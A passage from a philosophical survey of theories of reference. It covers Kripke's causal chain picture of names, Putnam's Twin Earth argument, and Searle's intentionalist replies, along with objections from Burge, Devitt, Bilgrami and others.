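Kripke has two objections, the first of which is another counterexample. Suppose most people now know that Dedekind discovered the axioms, but one speaker has missed the news. The man to whom most people attribute the axioms is Dedekind, but this speaker still means Peano by "Peano" and still has a false belief about him. The second objection is that the proposal violates the condition against circularity. People attribute the theorem to Gödel by saying things like "Gödel proved the theorem", but this attributes it to him only if they already use the name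 to refer to him. If everyone in the community used "Gödel" for the man to whom the community attributes the theorem, no one would have attributed it to anybody in particular.

Strawson had a way to avoid this circle in a footnote to *Individuals*, where he allowed a speaker's identifying description to mention somebody else's reference but not the speaker's own. One reference could then "borrow its credentials" from another, which might borrow them from a third, until the series ended with someone who could identify the object independently. A speaker might use "Gödel" to mean the man whom Joe calls "Gödel", and Joe might rely on Harry.

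Kripke saw a good insight in this, but thought the speaker usually does not know enough for it to work. The speaker may not know whom Joe relies on. If Harry relies on the speaker, the series is circular and never reaches Gödel. Most speakers cannot say where they first heard the name.

A confident memory of where one learned a name is not enough to fix its reference either. Imagine a speaker who learned "Cicero" from Smith and others, who use it for the Roman orator. He later comes to believe that he learned it from Jones, who has never heard of the orator and uses the name for a notorious German spy. If the speaker means "the man whom Jones calls 'Cicero'", he would now refer to the spy. Kripke holds that he still refers to the orator, because he actually got the name from people who used it for the orator. On this view, the series of speakers that Strawson describes determines reference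 even when the speaker is wrong about it.

Robert Nozick pointed out to Kripke that description theorists had a more general reply. If anyone found a complete theory of reference that could be stated without mentioning reference, the theory would supply a description. The referent of "Gödel" would be the one thing that stood in the relevant relation to the speaker's use of the name. Kripke accepted this reasoning but knew of no such theory. He said that any description obtained this way would have to be completely different from the kind that Frege, Russell, Searle and Strawson had in mind.

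### Baptism and the chain

Kripke offered a different picture of how names get their reference. Parents name their baby and talk about the child to their friends, other people meet the child, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker as if along a chain. Someone at the far end may hear the name "Feynman" in a market and use it to refer to Feynman, even though he cannot remember who said it and knows almost nothing about physics.

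Each chain begins with what Kripke calls a baptism, when someone introduces the name. Usually that person points to the object or is acquainted with it in some other way, but a description can also fix the reference, as it may have done for Neptune. Everyone who then picks up the name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. If someone hears about Napoleon and gives his name to a pet aardvark, the new use is causally connected to the Emperor, but the owner does not intend to keep the reference and so begins a new chain.

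Speaks notes that this divides the question of reference into how a name first gets its bearer and how it keeps that bearer as it spreads. The description theory explains why a name refers as it does by the psychology of the individual speaker, whereas Kripke's picture explains it partly by the history of a community, most of which the speaker may know nothing about.

Kripke insisted that he had only a better picture, not a theory with necessary and sufficient conditions. "Santa Claus" may go back through a series of speakers to a historical saint, but children who use the name now probably do not refer to him. A teacher may tell her class that George Smith squared the circle, using her neighbour's name because it is the first that occurs to her. A causal chain connects the neighbour with the pupils' use of the name, but it is not clear that they now have a false belief about him. If she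 had told them that an apple hit Newton, she would have passed on a reference to Newton. Kripke did not say exactly what distinguishes the two cases.

Kripke's picture also depends partly on the mind. It assumes that speakers can intend to use a name with the same reference as somebody else, so it does not explain reference without presupposing it. Kripke acknowledged this, and added that the description theory applies best to baptisms, including perhaps those done by pointing at the object. Searle later argued that the baptism and the intention to keep the reference both depend on intentional content.

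## Searle's theory of intentional content and Twin Earth, 1975 to 1983

Hilary Putnam extended the attack on descriptions from names to words for kinds of stuff, such as "water" and "gold". He argued that two people could be exactly alike inside and still refer to different liquids when they say "water". If he is right, nothing in a speaker's head fixes what the word refers to, so it is not enough for Searle to say that the content connected with a word is not a definition. Searle answered in *Intentionality* (1983), where he set out a general theory of mental content and applied it to Putnam's example and to proper names.

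### Twin Earth

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) argued that two old assumptions about meaning cannot both be true. One is that knowing a word's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of (for "rabbit", the set of all rabbits).

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, gave a longer and better-known version of the argument. He explained that by psychological states he meant narrow ones, which presuppose the existence of nothing except the person who is in them. Ordinary jealousy is not narrow, because one person can be jealous of another only if the other exists.

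Putnam then imagined a planet called Twin Earth, somewhere in the galaxy, where people speak English and almost everything is as it is here. The liquid in its rivers and lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long and complicated chemical formula, which he abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar₁ lived on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth, and they were alike in their appearance, feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. The argument runs:

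1. In 1750, Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ are in the same narrow psychological state when they use the word "water".
2. Oscar₁'s word is true of H₂O and not of XYZ, while Oscar₂'s is true of XYZ and not of H₂O.
3. Therefore, a speaker's narrow psychological state does not determine the extension of "water".
4. If a word's meaning determines its extension, the two men mean different things by "water", and their narrow psychological state does not determine the meaning either.

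Human bodies are mostly water, so the two men could not really be physical duplicates. Tyler Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, points out that this makes no difference, because the story works just as well with a substance that people do not swallow. In an example Putnam had already given, the pots and pans on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum", and only an expert could tell the two metals apart.

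The premise about extensions needs a defence, because Oscar₁ would have called a glass of XYZ "water". Putnam argues that when someone points to a glass and says "This is water" to explain the word, he assumes that its contents are the same liquid as most of what people around him call "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, he takes the explanation back. Chemists may take a long time to establish whether two samples are the same liquid. So an Englishman who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have made a mistake that his successors could correct without changing what the word meant.

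Jacquette (2016) objects in *Thoughts on Twin Earth* that if the Oscars mean by "water" only whatever they cannot distinguish from it in experience, then they both mean the same thing, which includes both liquids. That would keep meaning in the head, but it would also imply that a jeweller's customer who could not tell gold from a good imitation would be right to call the imitation gold. Searle instead accepted what Putnam said about the two liquids and denied that it refutes the view that meanings are in the head.

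Putnam also gave an everyday example. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he said that his concepts of the two were exactly the same, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which most speakers rely on a few experts who can recognise elms, aluminium or gold. Searle replied that Putnam's concepts could not be the same, since Putnam knew that elms are not beeches. This is true, but knowing that the two kinds of tree are different does not help to decide which of them is the elm.

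### Mode, content and conditions of satisfaction

Searle started with mental states instead of words. He thought that people can use words to represent things only because their minds can already represent things, so he regarded the philosophy of language as a branch of the philosophy of mind.

On Searle's theory, an intentional state has a psychological mode and an intentional content. Ava may believe, hope or fear that it will rain. These states have the same content but different modes. Modes also differ in their direction of fit. *Direction of Fit* (Kissine 2007) finds this notion already in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), though Searle did most to spread it. A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, which means that the belief needs correcting if it does not match the world. Desires and intentions have a world-to-mind direction of fit. If Ava wants rain and the day stays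 dry, she has not made an error, and only a change in the weather would give her what she wants. Searle gave states such as sorrow a null direction of fit. Someone who is sorry that it rained takes it for granted that it did, and is neither describing the weather nor trying to change it.

The content of a state sets its conditions of satisfaction, which are how the world must be for a belief to be true, a desire to be fulfilled or a perception to be accurate. Searle noted that the phrase "conditions of satisfaction" can mean either what a state requires or the thing in the world that meets the requirement. This ambiguity is harmless in most of his examples, but it matters a great deal for Twin Earth.

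Georgalis (2022), in *A Neo-Searlean Theory of Intentionality*, explains the theory with the Spanish explorer Juan Ponce de León, who wanted to find the Fountain of Youth. For Searle, an intentional object is whatever ordinary thing satisfies the content of a state. The fountain does not exist, so Ponce de León's desire had no intentional object. It still had a content, which specified what he would have had to find, and that content is enough to make it a desire for the Fountain of Youth and not for gold.

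The philosopher Tim Crane disagrees. He thinks that every intentional state must have an intentional object, even if that object does not exist, since otherwise the state would not be about anything. Georgalis answers that Crane has confused the idea of an object with an object. A theory of intentionality needs the idea, because a state's conditions of satisfaction specify what its object would be if it had one, but it does not follow that every state must have an object. Searle also does not need non-existent objects to distinguish a thought about Zeus from a thought about Pegasus, since different things would satisfy the two thoughts.

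The disagreement reflects an old worry about whether being about something is a relation. If A kicks B, both must exist, but a person can think of something that does not exist. Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who revived the subject of intentionality, therefore suggested that thinking of something is only "quasi-relational". On Searle's theory, this is possible because a mental state has its content whether or not its object exists, as Ponce de León's desire did whether or not there was a fountain. But the theory assumes here that the content already sets definite conditions, and does not explain how it comes to do so.

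### Why content is not a definition

Searle agreed with Putnam that nobody can define "water" by listing characteristics such as being clear, colourless and tasteless, an approach Searle called the checklist conception of definition. In his view, intentional content need not be a list of general characteristics.

Some intentional content is perceptual. A man may recognise his neighbour's walk without being able to say what is distinctive about it, but the way the walk looks to him still sets a condition that some people meet and others don't. Other intentional content is indexical, which means that what it picks out depends on who is thinking, when and where, as with "I", "now" and "this". Two people who both think "I am hungry" have thoughts of the same type, but each thought is about the person who has it. Putnam took such cases as a model for "water". Searle thought they showed only that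 the mind can represent things indexically.

The content of an intentional state also depends on what else a person thinks and is able to do. Ponce de León could not have wanted to find the Fountain of Youth unless he had also believed that people grow old, that fountains contain water and that one can travel to places one has never seen. Searle called such a system of connected beliefs, desires and other intentional states the Network. He held that the Network rests on the Background, a set of capacities, habits and practical know-how that do not themselves represent anything. Ponce de León knew how to walk and drink, for example, without consulting a belief about how to do so. Searle thought such capacities must exist because a person who needed a further representation to apply each representation could never apply any of them.

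Searle also held that computers have no such Background and therefore no intentional states. Richard Rorty, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, thought that nothing in Searle's theory of content supported this, and that an opponent who compared the mind to a computer program could adopt the theory unchanged. He thought the book's main achievement was its explanation of how a mental state can pick out one particular thing and not just a kind of thing.

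### Causal self-reference

That explanation starts from perception. Suppose that a woman sees a yellow station wagon in front of her. Searle described the content of her visual experience roughly as follows:

There is a yellow station wagon there, and its being there is causing this visual experience.

The experience appears in its own conditions of satisfaction, a feature Searle called causal self-reference. He had good reason to include the causal clause. Suppose there is a yellow station wagon in front of the woman, but a drug, rather than the car, has produced her experience. Everything is as it looks to her, yet she does not see the car. Searle's conditions explain why, since they require the car to cause the experience.

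Causal self-reference is also meant to solve what Searle called the problem of particularity. In Rorty's version, someone on Earth strokes a rabbit while her double on Twin Earth strokes an exactly similar rabbit in exactly similar surroundings. Each sees only her own rabbit. Michael Martin states the general difficulty: if the two experiences seem just the same, they presumably have the same content, so that content can't depend on which rabbit is there.

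Searle denied that the contents are the same. Only the rabbit causing the Earth woman's experience can satisfy it, and only the rabbit causing her double's experience can satisfy that one. The experiences are of the same type, but they are different tokens, or individual events, and each refers to itself.

To recognise his wife, Sally, a man needs more than an experience caused by the woman in front of him, since a perfect double could cause the same experience. Searle therefore brought in the Network of the man's other beliefs and memories. The man remembers certain earlier experiences and believes that the woman he now sees is the one who caused them, which would be false of the double.

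Wenzel, in *Where After All Are the Meanings?* (2004), defends this account with a similar story. Someone secretly replaces your girlfriend with a copy so good that you would never notice. If you found out, you would not be satisfied with the copy and would ask what had happened to her. Wenzel concludes that you had been thinking of her, and not of anyone exactly like her, before you knew there was a difference. The story is good evidence that people's thoughts require more than a match in appearance. But it does not show that the mind alone makes her the person who satisfies the requirement. She satisfies it because you met her, and not the copy, in the past.

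Searle defined "water" along the same lines. In an interview, Man Without Qualities' *Searle on externalism*, he suggested that water is any substance that is the same liquid as whatever is causing "this visual experience". People can use this definition without knowing the chemical formula. Another advantage is that it does not rely on how water looks. In a later book, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Searle connected a general property such as being red with the power to cause a certain sort of experience. H₂O and XYZ have the same power to cause watery experiences, so appearances could not distinguish them.

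### Is this still internalism?

Internalism, as Searle defined it in the interview, is the view that the resources of the mind suffice to fix the conditions of satisfaction of intentional states and the meanings of words. Externalism is the view that a person's surroundings or history must help. To see which of them Searle's definition of "water" supports, let e₁ be the experience Oscar₁ has when he looks at a glass of water, and let e₂ be the matching experience of Oscar₂. The definition gives:

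For Oscar₁: x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as whatever causes e₁.

For Oscar₂: x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as whatever causes e₂.

If the content of both twins' thoughts is the pattern that the two conditions share, "the same liquid as whatever causes this experience", then Putnam was right that what the twins have in common does not fix what they refer to. The pattern determines an extension only in combination with a particular experience and its cause, and the cause is outside the head.

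Searle counted the contents as different because one concerns e₁ and the other e₂. His view is still internalist by Putnam's standard for narrow states, since Oscar₁'s experience is part of Oscar₁, and a state that refers only to that experience does not presuppose anyone else's existence. But Searle has to give up the idea that people who are exactly alike inside must have thoughts with the same content. Many internalists would be reluctant to do this, because they value internal content as something that duplicates share.

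Even content that mentions the experience e₁ does not by itself pick out H₂O, because what satisfies it depends on what caused e₁. Suppose that a prankster had filled Oscar₁'s glass with XYZ just before he looked at it, and that he would still have had e₁. The condition in his mind would have been the same, but XYZ would have satisfied it.

Searle can accept this because he placed the requirement in the head, not the thing that meets it. Wenzel quotes Searle's comparison with the phrase "the murderer of Brown", which stands for whoever murdered Brown, even if the speaker has no idea who did it.

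This is a fair reply to anyone who infers externalism simply from Oscar₁'s ignorance of what water is made of. But the comparison makes the problem look easier than it is, because the phrase "the murderer of Brown" contains a name and so already picks out a particular person. A purely general description, such as "the tallest mountain in the galaxy", would pick out the same mountain for both Oscars, because they live in the same galaxy. The twins can refer to different liquids only if the content of each man's thought includes something particular to him, which for Searle is the token experience.

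Critics have doubted that Searle is entitled to put causation inside experience. The philosopher Michael Devitt called the account "magic", as Wenzel reports, because it seems to allow a mind to refer to part of the world by intending to. Rorty asked in the London Review of Books whether Searle was playing fair. Since Hume, philosophers had thought that experience could not contain causation, and Searle had put it there just when he needed an answer to Kripke and Putnam. Rorty did not decide whether this was a trick or a stroke of genius. The charge of magic goes too far, because Searle claimed that experiences require a causal connection, not that an intention creates one. The drugged woman's experience shows what happens when that connection is missing.

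### Burge's objections

In *Other Bodies*, Burge drew a stronger conclusion from Twin Earth than Putnam, who had described his Oscars as duplicates even in their thoughts. Burge imagines Adam and his counterpart on Twin Earth, neither of whom knows any chemistry. When Adam says "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope", he hopes that there is water nearby. His counterpart utters the same sounds but hopes that there is XYZ nearby, which Burge calls "twater". Burge concludes that their thoughts differ in content, so the two men do not share a single thought about different things.

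Burge blamed this mistake partly on the claim that "water" is indexical. The word "here" stands for different places depending on where the speaker is, even though the language stays the same, but "water" does not shift in this way. If Adam flies to Twin Earth, looks at a lake of XYZ and says "That is water", he is still speaking English, so he is wrong. He would be right if "water" meant "the same liquid as what we call 'water' around here" and "here" now meant Twin Earth.

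Burge was arguing against Putnam's wording, but his objection applies equally to Searle's. If "this visual experience" means the one Adam is having at the lake, then XYZ counts as water. To avoid this, Searle has to say that the definition concerns earlier experiences, and it is unclear which, since hardly anyone remembers first seeing water. Burge's example of aluminium is harder for Searle to answer, because people can use the word without any idea of what aluminium looks like. They have had no experience that could fix the definition, so the content must somehow rely on other people's experiences. Searle gave other people this role in his account of proper names.

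An internalist can still resist the conclusion that Adam and his counterpart differ in what they think. Burge identified contents by the clause that follows "hopes that" or "believes that" in a correct report. In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content* (2003), Brian Loar replied that such clauses are too coarse. Someone who does not realise that he has heard of the same man twice may judge that the pianist Paderewski plays well, and also judge that Paderewski does not play well. He must be thinking of one man in two ways, as with Hesperus and Phosphorus, but here both reports use the same name. This shows that there is more to a thought's content than a report conveys, but not that the rest of the content could fix reference by itself.

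Burge criticised causal self-reference in "Vision and Intentional Content" (1991), an essay in a volume on Searle's work. He found it implausible that ordinary visual experiences refer to themselves and to their own causes. Animals and small children see things, but it is doubtful that their minds can represent experiences. Burge preferred to say that a visual experience picks out a particular object in roughly the way a particular use of the word "that" does. The object must cause the experience, but the experience need not represent this fact.

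Searle answered that by calling an experience self-referential, he meant only that it figures in its own conditions of satisfaction. He had never supposed that a child or a dog thinks about its experiences. The long sentence about the station wagon is a philosopher's statement of an experience's conditions of satisfaction, and a creature can have an experience with those conditions without understanding the sentence.

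This answers the complaint about animals but weakens the reply to Putnam. Fukui (1999), in *Perception, Intentionality and Self-Reference*, argues that Searle failed to distinguish sharply between what an experience represents and its conditions of satisfaction. If the car must cause the experience, then causation is one of those conditions, but it does not follow that the woman's mind represents it. Searle needs the causal requirement to be part of what is in her mind, because otherwise he has only described from outside how her experience is connected with the car, which an externalist could also do.

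### Bilgrami on realism and internalism

Akeel Bilgrami challenged the motive for Searle's internalism. As the title of "Realism Without Internalism" (1989) indicates, he thought Searle had tied together two separable claims, realism and internalism. Realism is the claim that people really have beliefs and desires, which are not just a convenient way for observers to describe their behaviour. Beliefs and desires can be real even if their contents depend on the person's surroundings. Donald Davidson illustrated the general point with sunburn, which is a real condition of the skin, although a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it.

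In a passage that Rorty quotes, Searle explained that he joined the two claims because the brain is all that people have for representing the world. In his view, outside causes matter to language and thought only to the extent that they affect the brain. He wrote that everyone is already a brain in a vat, and "the vat is a skull". His general reply to externalists, which he repeated in the interview with Man Without Qualities, was that their arguments refute checklists and mostly rest on a misunderstanding of indexicals.

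The passage about the vat shows that a person cannot use a fact that has no effect on her brain. This does not contradict externalists, who claim that the chemistry of water helps determine what Oscar₁'s thoughts are about, not that he uses it. Similarly, the origin of a burn helps determine whether it is a sunburn, although it makes no difference to how the burn feels. To rule out the externalist view, Searle also needs the premise that only something a thinker can use could determine what she is thinking about. His remarks on indexicals do not supply this premise, because everyone in the dispute agrees that an indexical refers to different things in different surroundings.

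### Georgalis's thought-tokens

Georgalis defends most of Searle's theory but thinks it leaves out an ambiguity in the question of what somebody is thinking about. His example is the sentence "Up quarks have color". Georgalis says he knows next to nothing about quarks, but he can sincerely express a thought with this sentence, and so can a particle physicist. By the ordinary rules for reporting what people think, they have the same thought. But what Georgalis has in mind when he utters the sentence is almost nothing like what the physicist has in mind.

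Georgalis therefore distinguishes a thought from a thought-token, which is what a person thinks on a particular occasion, identified from her own point of view. She can identify it without inspecting anything inside her mind, as long as she can produce a sentence that other speakers would accept as suitable. What the thought-token is about, for her, answers the subjective version of the question, while the ordinary practice of reporting thoughts answers the objective version. He holds that Searle relied on this distinction without stating it in his solution to the puzzle about swapping names in belief reports, and that the solution fails until someone makes the distinction explicit.

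Georgalis thinks that intentionality implies consciousness, as do several other philosophers writing since about 2000. The others usually argue that there is something it is like to believe one thing rather than another, just as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Georgalis rejects the comparison because nobody has said what the supposed feeling of a belief is. He argues instead from a person's ability to say what she is thinking.

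His distinction gives a natural description of the two Oscars. Subjectively they have the same thing in mind, but objectively one is thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. The objective answer, however, then depends on the practices of each man's community and the liquid around it, as Putnam and Burge said. Twin Earth does not threaten the subjective answer, but that answer does not explain why a man who knows almost nothing about up quarks is thinking about them rather than some other particle.

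## Searle's reply to Kripke, 1982 and 1983

Searle published his reply to Kripke first as an article and then as a chapter of *Intentionality*. The article, *Proper names and intentionality* (1982), aims to fit names into a general theory of mind and language, and argues that such a theory supports the "so-called descriptivist" view. Searle thought it was easy to see why people name things, since they need to talk about the same thing repeatedly, often when it is not in front of them. The chapter, *Proper names and Intentionality* (1983), explains why he still found names puzzling. In his view, the world does not come to us already divided into objects, and nobody can name an object, or know that a name belongs to it, without some way of representing it besides the name.

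His main argument is short. *John Searle's Philosophy of Language* (2007), a collection of essays on his work, quotes the passage that contains it:

1. Referring to something in words is a form of referring to it in thought, or depends on doing so.
2. A thought refers to something only in virtue of intentional content.
3. Therefore, reference by name depends in some way on intentional content.

Kripke could accept the first premise, because his own picture relies on speakers' intentions. The second is more contentious, at least if intentional content is wholly in the speaker's head, as Searle held. Anyone persuaded by the Twin Earth thought experiment will reject it in that form. So Searle also had to show that intentional content gives the right answers in Kripke's cases, and that a chain of speakers cannot preserve reference without it.

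### What the content may be

Searle thought that Kripke had attacked a crude version of descriptivism. The philosopher S. Marc Cohen lists Searle's corrections in his lecture notes, *Searle* (2008). The content that a speaker connects with a name need not consist only of general terms, and it need not be in words. The speaker also doesn't need a detailed set of facts about the name's bearer, since being able to point him out may be enough. Searle also denied that any descriptivist had ever pictured a speaker sitting alone in his room and deciding to use a name for whoever fits a certain description.

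In Searle's example, a speaker may use "Baxter" to mean the man she can recognise as Baxter, the man to whom someone introduced her as Baxter, or the man she saw baptised as Baxter. None of these contents is purely general, because each involves the speaker and her abilities or past. She may also be unable to say what she recognises about Baxter's face. Searle called the causal element in such contents Intentional causation. On his theory, her meeting with Baxter is part of what she thinks, just as the station wagon's effect on the viewer is part of what the viewer sees.

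These corrections suggest an answer to Donnellan's story of the child who meets Tom at a party. Even if the child remembers nothing distinctive about Tom, he may be able to think of him as the man this faint memory comes from. But the corrections do not help with a speaker who has never met Feynman and knows only that Feynman is a physicist. This speaker has no memory of Feynman and could not recognise him, so Searle needs some other content to fix the reference.

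Allowing so many sorts of content also makes Searle's theory harder to refute, but the theory still implies that nobody can use a name to refer to an object that satisfies none of the content they connect with it. Kripke's stories of ignorance and error are meant to show that people do this all the time.

### Necessity

Searle took Kripke's modal argument to be aimed at intentional content of any sort, not only at definite descriptions. He agreed that names are rigid but gave two reasons for thinking that descriptions can be rigid too.

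One reason is that some descriptions are already rigid. Searle held that this is true of any description that gives an object's conditions of identity, or what it takes to be that very object. Such descriptions are harder to give for people than for numbers. Cohen objects that Searle simply assumes that people have conditions of identity, which is part of what his opponents doubt. Even if people do have them, few speakers know what they are. Dayley (2006), in the student journal article *By Gödel I Do Not Mean Schmidt*, considers the description "second born of Michael and Susan Jones". Perhaps nobody else could have been their second child, but speakers do not know even this much about most of the people they name.

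Searle's other reason is that any description can be made rigid by indexing it to the actual world. Let T(x, w) mean that x teaches Alexander in the possible world w, and let @ be the actual world. The two descriptions then work as follows:

"The teacher of Alexander" picks out, in w, the one x such that T(x, w).

"The actual teacher of Alexander" picks out, in w, the one x such that T(x, @).

In a world where Aristotle becomes a doctor and someone else teaches Alexander, the ordinary description picks out the other teacher, but the indexed description still picks out Aristotle. According to *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023), making descriptions rigid became the main strategy for defending descriptivist theories of meaning, though Cohen and others doubt that it succeeds.

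Searle does not depend much on either answer, because his main claim is about what determines a name's reference. Kripke's example of Gödel and Schmidt is a direct objection to that claim.

### Gödel and Schmidt, worked twice

Searle agreed with Kripke that a speaker who knows Gödel only for the proof still refers to him, even if he stole it from Schmidt. But he thought Kripke had left out part of what the speaker has in mind. Besides thinking of Gödel as the author of the proof, the speaker can think of him as the man called "Gödel" in her linguistic community. Searle called this parasitic content, because it relies on other people's use of the name. Her whole content therefore includes at least two conditions:

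A(x): x proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

P(x): x is the man whom people in my community call "Gödel".

Normally the man who proved the incompleteness theorem is also the man people call "Gödel". In Kripke's story Schmidt proved the theorem, but people use the name for someone else, so on Searle's view the reference depends on which condition matters more to the speaker.

Suppose a student says "Gödel taught at Princeton". When someone tells her about the theft, she answers that in that case Gödel was a thief, but he was still the man she meant. She uses the name as other people do, so P determines whom she refers to. Her remark is true if Gödel taught at Princeton, whatever Schmidt did.

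Suppose a mathematician has just worked through the proof and says "Gödel was a genius". When he hears that Gödel stole the proof from Schmidt, he answers that he meant whoever wrote those pages, and that Schmidt was evidently the genius. Here the description "whoever wrote those pages" determines the reference, and the remark is true if Schmidt was a genius. Searle called this a secondary aspect use of a name. On his view, the speaker's intentional content fixes the reference in both cases.

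Dayley thinks people would more often say the mathematician had made a mistake about Gödel. Kripke can allow for both reactions by saying that the mathematician had Schmidt in mind but used a name that stands for Gödel. This seems the better description, because if a student overhears the remark and writes in an essay that Gödel was a genius, she has credited Gödel and not Schmidt. But this answer itself relies on intentions. Noonan's *The Problem of Reference Change* quotes Kripke's later account, in which a general intention determines what the name stands for in the speaker's language, and a specific intention determines whom the speaker wants to talk about on this occasion.

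Searle's answer for the student gives the correct referent, but it changes his original theory. In 1958 he required the bearer of a name to satisfy a sufficient number of the descriptions that users connect with it. Suppose the student knows ten of Gödel's supposed achievements, all of which were really Schmidt's. If she uses the name as others do, she still refers to Gödel, although P is the only one of her eleven conditions that he satisfies. For this speaker, P outweighs all the other conditions together, so it cannot be just another item in the cluster. In accepting this, Searle concedes most of what Kripke wanted to show about famous deeds.

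Cohen has a different objection, that the student's parasitic content does only half of what a Fregean sense should do. It fits Gödel but would not help her find him, and Cohen thinks it amounts to little more than a hope that she is referring to whomever she is supposed to be referring to. He is right that the content would not help her find Gödel, but it could still help determine whom she means if it is not circular, which is disputed.

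Rorty noticed that whenever Kripke pointed to something outside the speaker's head that seemed to determine reference, Searle put what Rorty called a facsimile of it inside. In this case, the facsimile is the speaker's thought about the community's use of the name.

### What a baptism needs

Searle also attacked Kripke's causal theory of names. According to Cohen, Searle thought it should be called the "external causal chain of communication theory". In Searle's view, the theory is a rival to descriptivism only if causes outside speakers' minds connect a name with its bearer. If the causes matter because speakers represent them, he thought, the theory is just another form of descriptivism.

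Searle first criticized the causal account of baptism, the act that gives an object its name. Santos (2017) reconstructs his argument most fully, in *Teria John Searle refutado a teoria causal da referência dos nomes próprios?* ("Did John Searle refute the causal theory of the reference of proper names?"). When a description introduces a name, as with Neptune, nobody denies that content fixes the reference. The disagreement is over naming by pointing. *The Causal Theory of Reference*, a set of lecture notes, gives the usual causal account, in which someone points at a new pet and says its name, and seeing the animal supplies the causal link. Searle replied that an object's effect on someone's nervous system is not enough to attach a name to it, because the person must perceive the object, and perception has intentional content.

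A more explicit version of the argument runs:

1. A baptism succeeds only if something settles which thing the name is for.
2. Many things take part in causing the namer's experience, so the causes alone do not settle this.
3. How the namer represents what she is naming does settle it.
4. Therefore, a baptism requires intentional content.

The second premise is the important one. Suppose a woman points at a cat and says "This is Felix". The cat is causing her experience, but so are the side of the cat that faces her and the surface of its fur, which reflects light into her eyes. She could also have been introducing a word for cats in general. Pointing does not distinguish between these possibilities, because a finger aimed at the cat is also aimed at its fur and at a member of the species. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is what the namer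 is naming the thing as. It supports Searle's remark that objects do not come to us already divided up. Even Devitt, who defended a strongly causal theory of names, came to accept that the namer must think of the object under some general category, such as animal.

The argument shows that a causal connection with the cat is not enough to fix reference, but the intentional content it requires may be minimal. Thinking "this animal" rules out the fur and the species but doesn't distinguish Felix from other animals. The obvious candidate for what does is that Felix is the animal in front of her. On Searle's theory, her experience represents this too, because it includes the condition that the animal is causing it. Someone who doubts that experiences include such conditions can hold instead that her mind supplies the category and her surroundings determine which animal she refers to.

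The category must also be broad enough to allow for mistakes. If Felix turns out to be a fox cub, the woman has still named him, so "this cat" would have been too specific. A causal theorist might try to do without a category by appealing to her behaviour. She follows the whole animal with her eyes, calls the name when he leaves the room and does not use it for tufts of fur. Searle would say that she behaves this way because she perceives an animal. But his argument does not rule out the reverse explanation, that her experience counts as an experience of an animal partly because she behaves this way.

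Minoski (2006), in *A Kripkean Response to John Searle*, replies more simply that a description used at a baptism only fixes the name's reference, as in Kripke's example of the metre. Searle can agree, because he did not treat the intentional content as a definition.

Minoski then looks for baptisms in which descriptions do not fix the reference. Parents can name one of two identical twins even though their reasons for choosing this baby have nothing to do with what distinguishes the two. In another example, a hospital hands a mother, Sophie, the wrong baby. She falsely believes that she gave birth to this child, but the name she chooses still belongs to the child in front of her. Minoski concludes that the baptism succeeds because of the object, not any description. These are good objections to a theory that recognises only general descriptions. Searle can answer that Sophie also thinks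 of the child as this baby, the one she is looking at, and that the baby in front of her satisfies this content. But he has to explain why this content matters more than her belief that she is naming the baby she gave birth to, just as he had to explain why P outweighs ten achievements.

### Intentions along the chain

Dayley objects to Searle that most people who use a name were not at the baptism and know nothing about it. So even if every baptism needs content, Searle's argument about baptisms does not show that later speakers refer by means of content.

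Searle's other criticism concerns later speakers. Kripke required each of them to intend to refer to the same object as the person who gave them the name, so Searle said the chain is not purely causal. Every link contains some intentional content, roughly "N is the object to which the person who gave me the name referred". Without that content, Kripke could not explain why someone who names an aardvark after Napoleon is not referring to the Emperor when he calls it.

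How much this proves depends on what Kripke's condition requires. If each new speaker must have a positive intention to keep the reference, Searle is right that content is present at every link. Noonan states the condition more cautiously, requiring at least that the speaker not intend to change the reference. The aardvark's owner does intend to change it, so the weaker condition is enough to exclude his case. A small child who picks up the name "Mozart" from her parents has no intention to change its reference, and may have no thoughts about what other people refer to. If "Mozart" already refers to the composer when she says it, some links in the chain lack the content Searle described. Searle might answer that her words do not yet refer to anybody, or that she defers to her parents without being able to say so.

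Devitt replied that content could not determine reference even if it were present at every link, because reference relates a person to something outside her, and nothing inside her could determine that relation. Santos reports two comparisons from a 1990 article. If Yvonne receives a pass from Raelene in volleyball, it is Raelene's pass because of something Raelene did with the ball. If Norm is Bruce's son, that is because of something Bruce did years ago. Nothing inside Yvonne or Norm could bring about these relations. Santos finds Devitt's argument convincing and thinks it defeats both of Searle's criticisms.

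Devitt's comparisons show less than he wanted. Suppose Yvonne intends to catch whatever Raelene throws next. Her intention is in her mind and determines which ball would satisfy it, even though it doesn't make Raelene throw one. Searle claims only that a speaker's intentional content sets the condition that the bearer of a name must meet. Devitt can still ask whether a condition about Raelene is entirely in Yvonne's head, since Yvonne had to come into contact with Raelene before she could think about her.

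### Names that work without a chain

Searle also looked for names that refer without any chain leading back to their bearers. If such names exist, reference does not require a chain.

One group of examples involves numbers. When a person counts up to 387, "387" refers to a number, but numbers are not physical and cannot start a causal chain, and nobody ever held a baptism for 387. Searle also mentioned names for things that do not exist yet. Santos adds the examples of Brasília, which was named while it was still a plan, and Hurricane Katrina, whose name he says meteorologists had chosen before the storm formed.

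Another example came from the philosopher David Kaplan, who raised it as an objection to Searle's side. Kaplan described Ramses VIII as one of a number of ancient pharaohs about whom nothing is known, yet people can apparently refer to him. Searle answered that they do know something about him, namely that he was a pharaoh called Ramses who ruled after one called Ramses VII. He then used the example against the causal theory. If we knew a great deal about Ramses VII and Ramses IX, but no causal chain led back to Ramses VIII, Searle thought we could still use the name "Ramses VIII" to refer to him without hesitation. In the same way, someone who knows that Washington has streets named "A", "B", "C" and so on can refer to M Street without any causal contact with it.

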